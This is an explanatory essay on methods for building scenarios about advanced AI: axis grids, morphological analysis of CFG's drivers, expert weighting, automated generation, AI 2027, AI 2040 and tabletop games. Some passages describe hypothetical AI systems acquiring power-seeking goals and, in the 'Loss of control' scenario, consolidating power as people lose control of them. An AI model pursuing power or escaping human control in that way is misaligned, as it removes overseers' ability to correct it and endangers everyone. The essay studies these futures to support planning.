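Koebe, Schillings and Schwarz used the method in a 2023 paper in the *Journal of Futures Studies* to explore how superintelligence might affect the health of whole populations. One axis is whether superintelligence dominates people, and the other is whether its effect on health is good or bad. Each of the four scenarios has a present-day analogy and its own recommendations.

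| Scenario | Does superintelligence dominate? | Effect on health | Analogy | Main recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored and controlled | Yes | Good | China's social credit system | Win public acceptance of monitoring; divide power over the system |
| Self-optimised | No | Good | Silicon Valley's hopes for a singularity | Teach people about health; ensure equal access |
| Profit-maximising | Yes | Bad | Facebook | Regulate monopolies; set up strong supervisors |
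| Manipulative | No | Bad | Disinformation about COVID-19 vaccines | Create trustworthy sources of information; regulate bots |

Koebe and colleagues say that they did not explicitly identify the driving forces. They adapted an earlier model, which sorted futures by whether superintelligence dominates and whether it is well or ill disposed towards people, and added health. This weakens the result because health is an outcome, not a driver. A health ministry would use scenarios to learn what could make people healthier or sicker, but this grid takes their health as given. A better second axis would have been who owns the system, or whether its developers succeed in giving it the aims they intended, because either could lead to good or bad health.

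The dominance axis is also unclear. Superintelligence is supposed to dominate in the profit-maximising scenario, yet most of the story is about companies using it to raise their profits, which leaves people in charge.

The two axes leave out the speed of takeoff, the number of systems and the date of their arrival. The paper treats superintelligence as a possible threat to human existence, but none of its scenarios ends in catastrophe. The worst involve new widespread diseases, higher health spending and a loss of public trust. The analogies to Facebook and vaccine disinformation may have contributed to this, since neither required superintelligence. The paper acknowledges that its examples are tied to the present and calls them metaphors. Experts also checked the scenarios for internal contradictions, but such a check cannot reveal a driver that is missing from all four.

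### More than two drivers

In a review of scenario-planning methods, Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios, compares the methods by how many drivers they use. The simplest use one, such as the timing of AGI or the difficulty of making AI safe. The economist Anton Korinek considered three cases for timing: AGI in about five years, AGI in about 20 years and business as usual. Anthropic has used three levels of difficulty for safety. Combining Korinek's cases with Anthropic's levels gives nine scenarios, which can overturn conclusions drawn from either driver alone. A planner who considered only timing might prefer AGI to come late, to leave more time for preparation. The same planner might prefer it early if making AI safe turned out to be easy.

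Convergence Analysis puts the limit at four to six drivers for reasoning through every combination by hand. Hua and Belfield's study of EU competition law reached that limit with five drivers. Four of them had three possible values and one had six, which makes 486 combinations. Hua and Belfield instead examined each driver separately, so they could not see most of the effects that drivers have in combination.

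Morphological analysis starts with all the combinations and uses rules to remove as many as possible. Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024) used it in *Projections of Earth's technosphere* to write scenarios for the next 1,000 years, as a guide to what astronomers might look for on other planets. They describe three steps: define the problem precisely and break it into drivers, list every combination of the drivers' values, and remove combinations whose values contradict each other. One of their tables has two kinds of economy, four kinds of government and two kinds of society, which gives 16 combinations.

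Planners usually look for contradictions between pairs of values, because a pair that cannot occur together rules out every combination that contains it. This is much less work than checking every combination, since nine yes-or-no drivers make 512 combinations but only 144 pairs of values. However, planners who check only pairs can miss cases where three values conflict even though any two of them are compatible.

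Removing "inconsistent" scenarios can mean removing impossible ones or merely unlikely ones. Haqq-Misra and colleagues first say that they remove scenarios that are "logically impossible or paradoxical", and a few lines later they say that they also remove unlikely ones. Anyone can check whether a combination is impossible, but calling it unlikely is a forecast. A group that removes unlikely scenarios may lose the surprises it was looking for.

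### The nine drivers of the Centre for Future Generations

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, used morphological analysis between August 2024 and April 2025 to build scenarios of advanced AI for policymakers. Its staff began with 25 drivers that could change major decisions, although the published lists name only 22. They then looked for drivers that were largely independent of one another and fell in the middle of the chain of cause and effect. They considered an economic crisis too far "upstream", because it would matter mainly by reducing investment in AI, and job losses too far "downstream", because they would follow from what AI could do. Nine drivers remained, each with a threshold that makes it either true or false.

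| Driver | True when |
|---|---|
| Useful agents | AI reliably does well-defined tasks of more than five steps that are common in low-to-average-paid jobs |
| Automated AI research | AI can make the whole research process at least three times as fast, whether or not anyone uses it that way |
| Guardrails | Safeguards in closed models and biological design tools prevent large-scale misuse |
| Scalable alignment | A known method gives AI its developer's goals even when people can no longer judge its work |
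| Narrow US lead | The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
| Open-weight models | Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10^27 operations |
| US–China rivalry | Both governments have launched big projects, such as investments above $10 billion, to win a decisive advantage |
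| Safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, agree binding limits on the most powerful models |

Yes-or-no drivers keep the arithmetic simple, but they put different cases in the same category. AI that makes research 2.5 times as fast counts as no automation, and making it 50 times as fast counts the same as making it three times as fast.

### From 512 combinations to 210

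Nine yes-or-no drivers give 2^9 = 512 combinations. CFG publishes four rules for discarding some of them.

| Rule | Values discarded | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | No automated research and no scalable alignment | Misalignment matters less while AI is weaker |
| Front-runner | A clear front-runner, a narrow US lead and no safety agreement | These cannot all be true at present |
| Open-weight | Open-weight models and no effective guardrails | Focus on the cases most relevant to policy |
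| Rivalry | US–China rivalry and no automated research | Governments would be unlikely to race without large gains from automation |

CFG does not say how many combinations survive, but the number follows from the rules. The alignment and rivalry rules have to be counted together because both involve automated research. Automated research, alignment and rivalry have eight combinations between them. All four with automated research survive. Of the four without it, only the one with scalable alignment and no rivalry does. That leaves 5/8 of the total. The front-runner rule discards one of the eight combinations of its three drivers and leaves 7/8. The open-weight rule discards one of four and leaves 3/4. No rule mentions useful agents. The result is

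512 × 5/8 × 7/8 × 3/4 = 210.

### How judgement reduced 210 to ten

The rules removed 302 combinations and left 210, about 200 of which CFG's staff had to remove or merge using their own judgement. They grouped the 210 into broad stories and asked which of these policymakers most needed to read. One was a US–China contest with automated research, a narrow American lead and no safety agreement. By the published rules, 24 of the 210 combinations fit that description. The staff gave a variant its own story only if changing another driver, such as open-weight models, would alter what policymakers should do.

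They arrived at about ten narratives, a number they had expected because they did not want to overwhelm readers. The narratives changed further after expert review. Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents the result as five scenarios with two endings each:

- *Plateau*: AI stops improving much and becomes widely useful (*A bright winter*), or open models fall into criminals' hands (*Decentralised mayhem*).
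- *Big AI*: a few companies sell capable agents that raise productivity (*The agent economy*) or become too powerful for governments to challenge (*Silicon blackmail*).
- *Diplomacy*: a serious AI incident slows development and leads to controlled progress (*Licensed utopia*) or to a pause that does not hold (*Unstable pause*).
- *Arms race*: the US and China compete until war breaks out (*Hot war*) or settle into a long rivalry (*Multipolar world*).
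- *Take-off*: AI automates its own research and becomes superintelligent, with good results (*The cognitive revolution*) or with people losing control (*Loss of control*).

The published chart places these scenarios on two axes, the speed of progress and the concentration of development. The axes came afterwards, as a reading aid, though a reader who saw only the chart could think the scenarios were built from them. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), the collected text of the scenarios, describes the axes as "not precisely defined".

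The four rules differ in the kinds of future they discard. CFG left out the future in which open-weight models are available without large-scale misuse, because it considered misuse more important for policy and wanted fewer scenarios. It said that it had not left this future out for being unlikely. The decision is reasonable for an organisation that advises governments on risk, but it would be a poor one for a charity deciding whether to build its services on free models, because the charity needs to consider the future in which they work well.

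Applied literally, the alignment rule removes futures with neither automated research nor solved alignment, so alignment is, oddly, solved in every remaining future without automated research. CFG probably meant that whether alignment is solved would make little difference in those futures. In that case, it should have merged each pair of combinations into one with alignment marked "either".

The front-runner rule comes closest to pure logic, since an American developer cannot be both more and less than a year ahead of its Chinese rival. But if a Chinese developer led, the rule would exclude a possible combination, because having no American lead would count as a lead of less than a year. CFG's explanation of the rule also describes a narrow lead as at least a year, the opposite of its own definition.

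The rivalry rule is a forecast about governments. They might well spend $10 billion because they expect automated research, before anyone has achieved it.

CFG's description of its open-weight rule does not match the values it prints. CFG says it left out futures with powerful open models but no misuse, which would mean leaving out those with working guardrails. The printed values instead discard open models with failed guardrails, which are the futures CFG wanted to keep. Correcting the values still leaves 210 combinations, but 70 of them are different. CFG seems to have followed its description, because in *Decentralised mayhem* hackers use an open model after others strip out its safeguards. Even the corrected rule fits badly, since the guardrails driver covers closed models and biological tools and does not record whether anyone misuses an open model.

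The most serious omission for an exercise about superintelligence is sudden takeoff, which CFG defined as going from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in less than a month. CFG left it out of the nine drivers because it classed it as an upstream driver that would mostly raise the chance of misalignment. The 512 combinations therefore do not separate a three-week takeoff from a five-year one. An institution that needs a year to change a syllabus or move its investments would care about that difference more than almost any other. It can borrow CFG's method but should choose its own drivers. It should also record whether it dropped each combination as impossible, unlikely or of no use, so that others can reconsider those dropped for the last two reasons.

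### Numbers that illustrate the stories

CFG also published a curve for each scenario showing how much computing power goes into the largest training run of each year. The curves begin from real data, including an estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 operations for xAI's Grok 3, and CFG consulted published figures on the limits set by power supply and chip production. It then chose growth rates to match the stories. Computing power initially grows 2.5-fold a year in *Plateau*, threefold in *Big AI*, 3.25-fold in *Diplomacy* and *Arms race*, and 3.5-fold in *Take-off*. Growth then slows, most in *Plateau* and least in *Take-off*. In *Loss of control* it speeds up again in 2031 and 2032 because the AI systems are trying to consolidate their power.

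CFG derived these curves from the stories, so the curves are not evidence for the stories. CFG says that comparing the curves is more useful than reading off single values. But the differences between the curves are CFG's own assumptions, so comparing them shows only how different CFG imagined the futures to be. A second set of curves, for scores on a test of AI research skills, works the same way, and CFG calls its interpretations there "demonstrative only". The numbers do make vague phrases such as "rapid progress" specific enough to dispute.

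### Letting experts weight the combinations

Some exercises have too many drivers for a small team to sort by discussion. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining the Differential Risk from High-level Artificial Intelligence*, used 14 drivers, including the speed of takeoff, the kind of AI that succeeds and the strength of international governance. Ten of these had three possible values and the other four had four, which gives 15,116,544 combinations (3^10 × 4^4). They surveyed specialists on how likely each value was and how much it would matter. They used the answers in a morphological analysis to find clusters of combinations, and wrote four scenarios: "balancing act", "accelerating change", "shadow intelligent networks" and "emergence".

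A survey can include more people than a workshop and shows where they disagree, but it also makes the scenarios depend on the respondents' forecasts. Convergence Analysis concludes that the four scenarios have only as much predictive value as those forecasts, which may be little, given how much experts disagree about AI and how far their answers change with the wording of a question. CFG decided against assigning likelihoods to its scenarios so that readers would consider every one.

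Rating each driver separately also gives little information about how the drivers are related. Suppose experts give a fast takeoff a 20% chance and a single dominant developer a 30% chance. If the two were unrelated, the chance of both would be 6%. If a fast takeoff always produced a dominant developer, it would be 20%. The analyst has to either ask about pairs of values or assume a relationship. For Kilian and colleagues' drivers, asking about every pair would take 981 questions.

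Clarke and colleagues, whose work Convergence Analysis also reviews, focused on the relationships between drivers. They drew a diagram of how 26 drivers influence one another and the chance of an existential catastrophe, so a planner can trace a policy's effect from one driver to the next. However, the diagram takes a lot of work to get right, and an unprecedented event may not follow the relationships it shows.

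Weighting scenarios by likelihood is most dangerous when the purpose is to find neglected futures. Combinations that few experts expect will score low and drop out, though some of them may be the ones nobody has prepared for.

### Generating scenarios by computer

The methods described so far produce combinations of values, but someone still has to work out what events would lead to each one. Polyscene, a program that Abdelwahed and colleagues described in October 2026, searches for these chains of events. The analyst gives it a starting situation, the actors and their objectives, and every action they can take, with each action's preconditions and effects. The analyst also sets the drivers, the future the organisation expects, its main concern, and a maximum number of events.

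The program then applies the usual tests of a good scenario as strict rules. Each actor must have a reason for what it does, such as furthering its own objectives or responding to another actor. Events must connect to one another. The chain of events must change something the organisation cares about and end differently from what the organisation expects. The program returns one chain for each combination of driver values that it can reach.

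The paper demonstrates this with a simplified version of Shell's exercise. The drivers are whether the oil producers stay united and whether there is war in the region. With at most three events, only two scenarios pass. In one, war breaks out, the United States resupplies its ally, and the producers impose an embargo. In the other, the producers fall out with one another and the economy grows. The example shows how the program works, but it does not show that the program could have foreseen 1973, because the paper modelled its events on the actual embargo.

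They also tried it on events whose outcomes they knew. In one trial, they described the relations between six countries (China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States) on 1 January 2021, using news data from the week before. Each driver was whether one of the 15 pairs of countries was at war. With 65 types of action and at most five events, the program took about eight seconds on a laptop to find eight scenarios, which between them put five pairs at war. Three of those pairs had fought by 1 January 2026: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. The other two, Iran and Ukraine, and Russia and the United States, had not. None of the remaining ten pairs went to war.

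Picking five of the 15 pairs at random would catch all three wars about once in 45 attempts, so the result is much better than chance. Chance is a weak comparison, though, because a newspaper reader in January 2021 could have named those three pairs as among the most hostile. The countries were also chosen and the rules written after the wars had begun, and even a two-day exchange of strikes counted as a war. The paper presents the trial as an illustration. A convincing test would fix the model now and compare its results with wars that begin later.

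The Russia–Ukraine war overlapped with both of the other wars, but none of the eight scenarios includes such an overlap, because scenarios were limited to five events and two separate wars needed more. When allowed seven events, the program found a scenario in which Russia fought Ukraine while Iran fought the United States.

In a second trial, on shipping routes, it predicted that container ships might avoid the Suez Canal, as they did from December 2023, but it gave the cause as a blocked canal rather than attacks on ships in the Red Sea. It did not predict the shutdowns at European factories in January 2024, including those of Tesla and Volvo Cars, because reaching a shutdown took too many steps. For the Panama Canal, it could not predict that the shipping company Maersk would move cargo by rail, because the model did not include a railway.

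That last miss shows why such a program is hard to use for superintelligence. It cannot produce an event that its developers did not think of, and nobody can list what a superintelligence could do or would want. The program is better suited to the years before superintelligence, when the actors are companies and governments whose options and motives people partly understand. A planner could model the release of a powerful system, the theft of its weights, a new licensing law and an agreement between rivals, then rerun the model whenever the situation changed, which would be hard to do with a workshop.

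### Drafting with language models

Language models need no such model of the world. They can suggest drivers, argue about whether two values conflict, and write the stories.

Sarma and colleagues used language models to write most of the prose in their RAND report on AGI forecasts. Between October and December 2025, they gave outlines to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and later Claude Opus 4.5. They report that the models repeatedly cited nonexistent papers, gave wrong years and misattributed quotations. The models also used outdated facts, confused separate concepts and overstated how certain sources were. They repeated points, changed terms from section to section and made unsupported claims. Correcting these errors took dozens of exchanges, and at the end every co-author checked every reference.

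Newer models have replaced these three, so their error counts are a poor guide to how many errors a group would find today. The same kinds of error are still worth checking for. Scenarios are harder to check than a literature review because a researcher can look up a citation but has no source to compare with a story about 2031. Smooth prose may also hide a step in the story that has no cause. One safeguard is for people to agree on the chain of events as a numbered list before a model turns it into prose.

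RAND's team saw no sign that the errors skewed its analysis in one direction, but it stayed alert to blind spots the models might share. That risk is greater when a group asks a model for the drivers themselves. If several institutions ask the same model the same question, they may all prepare for the same few futures.

### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends first on how many uncertainties could change the decision. If there is only one, three scenarios with different values for it are enough, and Convergence Analysis recommends starting with such simple methods. If there are two and they are real causes, the two-axis method will take a day or two to produce four stories that managers can remember. An institution should not choose this method merely because it is familiar, and should be suspicious if a scenario it already worries about doesn't fit any of the four combinations.

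Morphological analysis is better when three or more drivers matter or when their combined effects could reverse a conclusion. CFG's version took more than eight months, but much of that time went to consulting experts and writing detailed stories. Expert ratings help when there are too many combinations to discuss, provided the group keeps a few low-scoring ones. Building a model for a program like Polyscene is worthwhile only if the actors and their possible moves are well known and the institution plans to repeat the exercise often. Language models can help with any of these methods if someone has time to check the output.

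Most institutions could begin with a morphological analysis on a single sheet of paper. The accountants might list three possibilities for AI progress (it stops, continues or takes off), two for how long AI takes to spread (three years or 15) and two for the law in 2033 (it still requires a human signature or it doesn't). That makes 12 combinations. They could strike out the one in which AI stops improving, firms adopt it slowly and legislators abolish the signature requirement, since legislators would have little reason to. The other 11 include a takeoff inside one company while most firms go on hiring trainees as before. The accountants' four scenarios omit this case, in which students could enrol for years in a qualification that was about to lose its value.

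## Writing one detailed future and playing it out

The accountants' sheet lists 11 usable combinations but not the events that would bring any of them about. Some forecasters put almost all their effort into those events. They write one story with dates, make it as accurate as they can, and accept that it covers a single future. Groups can also play out such a story in a tabletop exercise, where participants play roles and make decisions as the scenario unfolds.

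### Writing forwards, a year at a time

In August 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Daniel Kokotajlo of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, posted *What 2026 looks like*. It was the most realistic history of the next five years he could write. He started with 2022, treated what he had written as settled, asked what would follow in 2023, and so on to 2026.

Events in later years therefore depend on those in earlier ones. In the story, an AI system matches human experts in 2025 at Diplomacy, a board game where players negotiate with and betray one another. Its developers build a language model into a larger system and train the whole system on the game. In 2026, companies use the same technology to make assistants that do serious paid work.

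Kokotajlo wrote forwards to avoid choosing an ending and then arranging events to reach it, as most authors do. He told Jasmine Sun in an interview that most fiction sets out to entertain or prove a point, whereas he thought it was worth trying to predict what would happen. Writing forwards makes it harder to steer towards a conclusion, but the author can still be biased. Someone who expects rapid progress will see it as the natural next step every year. Errors also accumulate, because a mistake about 2023 affects everything after it.

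Kokotajlo admitted that at several points the next event in his story struck him as implausible, and that he kept it because he could think of nothing better. He expected reality to depart from the story quickly, and he challenged anyone who later held this against him to produce an equally detailed story of their own from 2021. In an interview for Collier's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), he described each year as his best guess at a plausible continuation and said he was not confident that every detail would come true.

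The essay's detail did help readers correct him, because it gave them specific claims to check. Katja Grace, a fellow researcher, pointed out that he had probably exaggerated how many Americans get their news from social media, and he added a note saying so.

### The making of *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo planned to continue until the story reached a singularity, extinction or utopia, but he stopped at 2026. He later worked on scenario planning at OpenAI and now directs the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Millions of people have read it, and its early predictions have held up well. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content, the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it to be more engaging, and hundreds of people reviewed it.

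The team wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then each later period until it reached an ending. It then discarded the draft and wrote the whole scenario again. The team was not aiming for any particular outcome, and the scenario ended in human extinction. The team then wrote a second branch from roughly the same premises to show how things could end better.

The first ending therefore deserves more weight as a forecast than the second. The team reached the first by working out what would follow from earlier events, but it wrote the second to arrive at a more hopeful outcome, which is close to the practice Kokotajlo criticised in 2021.

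Alongside the story, the team spent months on quantitative models and background research, and these shaped the text to very different degrees.

| Subject of the research | How the team used it |
|---|---|
| Computing power | Copied the results directly into the story |
| Date of AGI | Chose 2027 from Kokotajlo's own estimate and an early, crude model; used the later model mainly as a check |
| Takeoff | Chose which milestones to show, such as an AI that outperforms the best programmers, and how much each speeds up research |
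| The AI systems' goals | Decided that the systems would end up wanting things that help with almost any aim, such as power |
| Security | Confirmed that theft of a leading model was likely, and settled details of the cyberattacks |

Computing power is the only part of the story that came close to being generated by the models, though many readers assumed that all of it was. Anyone judging a scenario with technical appendices should ask which numbers came from a model and which the writers chose first and checked afterwards.

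The date in the title caused a similar misunderstanding. Before publication, further modelling and new evidence moved Kokotajlo's median date for AGI to 2028. The team kept 2027 because rewriting would have taken a long time without changing the story's implications, and explained the difference in a footnote. Kokotajlo still considered 2027 the most likely single year, which is consistent with a later median. For example, if a forecaster gives a 10% chance to the years before 2027, 25% to 2027 and 20% to 2028, and spreads the rest over many later years, 2027 is the most likely year, but the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until 2028.

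The team also drew on more than a dozen tabletop exercises with hundreds of participants. Writers working alone can easily make a rival government do whatever suits the plot, but in an exercise, the player representing that government will look for a way to win.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied independent estimates of timelines, takeoff and revenue. After publication the team offered $100 for each error that readers found, at least $250 for an argument that would have substantially changed the scenario, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative. The main weakness of a single scenario is that it covers only one possible future, and the $2,500 payment partly makes up for this by encouraging other people to write others.

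### A scenario that recommends a future

In July 2026 the same four writers, with Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt, published the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a normative scenario subtitled *Plan A*. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing towards superintelligence, which arrives in 2040. The AI Futures Project explained in its announcement that, without the agreement, the story would have reached superintelligence in 2030. The team recommends that governments adopt the plan but does not predict that they will. The later events are its predictions of what would follow if they did.

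The plan starts from the AI Futures Project's view that AI companies will probably build systems smarter than people within one to ten years, and that people will lose control of those systems if the race continues. Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) sets out the plan's other main assumptions in plain terms:

- The American government makes only good choices. The team grants itself this by fiat, but other countries still follow their own interests and cheat when cheating pays.
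- China accepts the deal because it shares some of the fears and, being behind, would gain from an enforced tie.
- Inspectors can locate 98.5% of existing AI chips, and a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.
- Equipment for monitoring data centres could be ready in one or two years.
- Developers can safely contain AI as capable as the best human experts, even if they do not fully trust its aims. They pause at that level in the mid-2030s and use such systems to work out how to align stronger ones.

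Some of a scenario's assumptions matter more than others. In AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research, companies resume building stronger systems in January 2030, once they are confident that nobody can steal the systems. The plan would still work with a later date, but it would be at risk of failing if the parties could never agree on whether theft was possible. Marking assumptions in this way would improve any scenario, because critics could skip the dates that make no difference.

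Much of the plan relies on an estimate in the same list. The team thinks that cutting the computing power available for research tenfold would make an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 3.5 and 8. An explosion that would otherwise take six months would then take three years, with an 80% range of 21 months to four years.

Mixing advice with prediction can confuse readers. Richard Ngo, a researcher who reviewed drafts for the team, objected that readers cannot tell which events the team wants and which it included for realism. Mowshowitz replies in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that any single story has to balance hope and realism, and notes that the team published a supplement to separate the two. Few readers open supplements, so an institution writing its own normative scenario should label events in the text itself as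 "we recommend this" or "we expect this".

### The probability of a chain of steps

A detailed story comes true only if every step in it happens, so each added step makes it less likely. Its probability is the chance of the first step times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. If a story has ten steps, each 80% likely given those before it, its probability is 0.8^10, or about 11%. With 20 such steps, it falls to about 1%.

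Added detail nevertheless tends to make a story feel more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that such a break would occur. The second group gave the higher probability, although both events together can't be more likely than the break by itself. The invasion gives a reason for the break, which makes the break easier to imagine. Scenario writers give reasons throughout their stories, so their readers are especially prone to this error.

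In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) defined AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They broke its arrival by 2043 into a series of necessary steps and multiplied the probabilities, which gave a result below 1%. This is far lower than the probability implied by the dates forecasters now give for AI that can do all white-collar work, partly because "nearly all valuable tasks" includes physical ones.

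Such calculations are sensitive to small changes. Raising the probability of each of ten steps from 80% to 95% raises the combined probability from 11% to 60%. Forecasters can also easily set the later probabilities too low, because each should assume that all the earlier steps have succeeded. If researchers have already overcome five serious obstacles by 2035, progress has probably been fast, and they are more likely to overcome the sixth than it seems today. The multiplication also gives the right answer only if every step is necessary, so the chain should not include a step that engineers can find a way around.

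A scenario's ending may be much more likely than the exact story that leads to it. Suppose nine stories each have a 5% chance, no two can both happen, and all end with people losing control of AI. Each story will probably turn out false, but the chance that people lose control is at least 45%.

People who discuss AI risk on internet forums complain that someone will hear one story of disaster, object that humans could just switch the machine off, and dismiss the wider risk along with the story. Optimists have the same difficulty, because a detailed account of how everything turns out well is just as easy to refute. The important question is how many of the possible futures end well and how many end badly, but that is much harder to argue about than a single plot.

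Readers can test an objection by removing the step it disputes and checking whether the ending could still happen. Without the theft of an American model, the race in *AI 2027* would lose some of its pressure, but American companies would still be competing with one another. If superintelligence is impossible to build, however, every version of the story fails. An objection that rules out the ending should change a reader's view of the risk, while one that leaves the ending possible should mostly lead the writers to revise the plot.

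### What detail exposes

The best argument for writing one improbable story is that it exposes gaps that are easy to miss in general claims. The AI Futures Project calls this "scenario scrutiny". It believes that most AI policy proposals would fail a simple test, in which someone tries to write a detailed and plausible story where the proposal succeeds. For example, supporters of the proposal "The two countries should limit economic growth driven by AI" may discover its difficulties only when they have to describe who limits what in 2034.

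The team's own plan supports the argument. Its members wanted governments to set up cap-and-trade systems for computing power and robots. This is fairly easy for chips, because they can all be measured in operations per second. The AI Futures Project concedes that it has found no equivalent for robots, so nobody yet knows what unit the robot permits would use. It also proposes limits on AI's ability to persuade people, but cannot define how persuading differs from teaching.

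Other people found gaps because the plan was specific enough to examine. The researcher Tom Davidson noticed that the agreement lets computing power pile up for years while limiting how companies use it. If the agreement collapsed, the race would restart with far more hardware. The team's answer is to put new data centres where the rival power can destroy them. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that none of the plans has the American government taking over the AI companies, though it has strong political motives to do so.

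A story can also hide a gap if its writers declare the problem solved. Friedman's main complaint in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* is that nobody can stress-test a policy by assuming the political change it depends on. Friedman argues that the deal attracts China by giving it access to research and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington would be least willing to make. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look like containment to Beijing. Inspectors who can check whether each side keeps its promises still cannot make either side want the deal.

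Friedman is right about the plan's adoption. The team assumed a wise American government, so its story is no evidence that a real one would agree to the plan. The years after 2029 are a fairer test, since other countries remain free to cheat and the team had to explain why cheating would not be in their interest. Andy Masley, an early reviewer whom Mowshowitz quotes, had no firm view on the assumptions about rapid progress, difficult alignment and good global governance. Given those assumptions, he was surprised by how hard it was to find flaws in the conclusions.

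According to Friedman, individual members of the team put the chance that governments adopt the plan at between 3% and 15%, and the team estimates about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Multiplying the chance of adoption by the remaining 52% gives a 2% to 8% chance that the agreement is adopted and lasts a decade without serious impairment. The plan is a recommendation, so it should be judged by whether working towards it does more good than working towards something else, even though odds this low would be damning for a forecast. Marius Hobbhahn, also quoted by Mowshowitz, first thought that too many unlikely things had to go right, then decided that this reflected how hard the problem is.

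### Whether to attach probabilities

Planners in the intuitive-logics tradition don't assign probabilities to scenarios, partly because they have no base rate and partly because managers who hear that one of four scenarios has a 60% chance may plan for that one and forget the others, which returns them to relying on a single forecast. A probability also doesn't help planners judge whether a long story deserves attention, because it will be close to zero however good the story is.

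Forecasters answer that readers will supply a number if the writers do not. Many people took the title of *AI 2027* to mean that the team expected AGI that year, despite the footnote. A board told only that a scenario is "plausible" also cannot tell whether to spend £10,000 or £10 million on preparing for it. If forecasters state a probability, critics can offer a bet, and over many predictions people can check whether the events a forecaster called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time.

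Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios, not as point estimates to optimise around. They compare AGI to a war over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for without first agreeing on how likely it is. In their view, planners should pick scenarios that are plausible, would matter a great deal and have had too little preparation. Forecasters should then answer conditional questions about how the chance of an event would change under each available strategy. Knowing only that an event has a 20% chance is little help to a decision maker who needs to know whether a particular action would raise or lower it.

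This advice fits best with giving probabilities to particular events and not to the whole story. The accountants could ask forecasters how likely it is that most firms will have stopped hiring trainees by 2033, and how much more likely that becomes if a company releases AI that can complete an audit alone. A rough answer may be enough. If a new qualification costs £1 million and would prevent a loss of £10 million if hiring stopped, it is worth the money at any probability above 10%. Two forecasters who put the chance at 20% and 60% would therefore give the same advice.

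### Running a tabletop exercise

In a tabletop exercise, players decide what a government or company does, whereas in a written scenario the writers predict it. Armies have long used such games, and emergency planners, companies and business schools have adopted them.

The AI Futures Project has run its exercise more than 30 times, with participants including researchers from leading AI companies, congressional staff and journalists. The exercise takes four hours and suits 8 to 14 people. It begins in April 2027 of the team's scenario, when an American company has just built an AI that outperforms the best programmers and China has stolen a copy. The team chose that month because it is the last point in the scenario that feels to them anything like a robust prediction. After that, governments start to consider extreme measures, and the team would rather see what players do than rely on its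 own guesses.

An institution can build a smaller game around its own decision. The accountants might use the case missing from their four scenarios, in which one company reaches takeoff while most firms go on hiring trainees as before. With ten players and an umpire, an afternoon could run as follows:

1. **Roles (30 minutes with the briefing).** Two players each represent the AI company, the government, the accounting firms and the professional body. One represents students and one plays the AI system. Each receives a page describing their aims, their powers and what they know. Only the company's players and the AI's player learn how capable the system has become.
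2. **Opening situation.** It is January 2029. The company's internal system can audit a large business without help, but its public products cannot. The professional body is about to enrol another year of students.
3. **Turns (five of 30 minutes).** Each turn covers six months. Players negotiate openly or in private, then give the umpire a written order, such as "release the system to two firms" or "suspend enrolment".
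4. **Adjudication.** The umpire decides what happens when the orders meet and announces as much as each player could know. For uncertain results the umpire can state the odds and roll a die. If a bill to abolish the human signature has a one-in-three chance, it passes on a 1 or a 2.
5. **Debrief (60 minutes).** Players leave their roles and reveal what they concealed. The group goes back through the turns and records where someone lacked information, authority or time. It also notes which results came from the players' choices and which from the umpire or the die.

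Adjudication, or deciding what happens as a result of each move, is the hardest part of a game to design. In *Intelligence Rising*, players represent the United States, China and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu as they compete to build transformative AI. The game began in 2018 as a free-form exercise, and its designers gave it a more rigid structure in 2019. In a free-form game, an umpire can accept a move that nobody anticipated, but the result depends heavily on what that umpire believes about AI. Fixed rules treat every group alike and make sessions easier to compare, but they reflect the designers' beliefs, for example in how much research a team must do before it reaches the next level of capability.

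The accountants should probably use a free-form game for their first attempt, because they do not yet know which moves matter. They could write rules for those moves later if they wanted to repeat the game with other committees.

### Learning from a game

Games are good at uncovering practical problems inside the institution that runs them. In the third turn, the players for the professional body might decide to suspend enrolment and then discover that only the annual meeting of members can do so. They might also learn that the firms had known about the new system for a year and had no reason to tell them. These findings hold whether or not superintelligence arrives, because they concern the body's own rules and contacts. Participants in exercises also tend to report clearer roles and better teamwork, though these are their own impressions.

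A game also produces moves that the organisers did not expect. One such move is enough to show that an option exists, and the planners can then study it by other means.

The outcomes are much weaker evidence. Most runs of the AI Futures Project's exercise end with superintelligence. Every run includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few reach a third world war. These frequencies are a poor basis for estimating probabilities. Play starts with an AI that outperforms the best programmers and with research already accelerating, so the organisers have assumed much of what sceptics dispute. The players are mostly people willing to spend four hours on the subject, and an American playing China's leaders may only be acting out what Americans believe about them. The players also don't risk losing money, office or their lives when they escalate.

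Agreement between the games and the written story is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the team used early exercises to write *AI 2027*, and the exercise it now offers starts from a situation in that story. If players keep arriving at similar endings, the shared starting point may be the reason. A better check would be to have people who doubt the scenario design the opening and choose the umpire.

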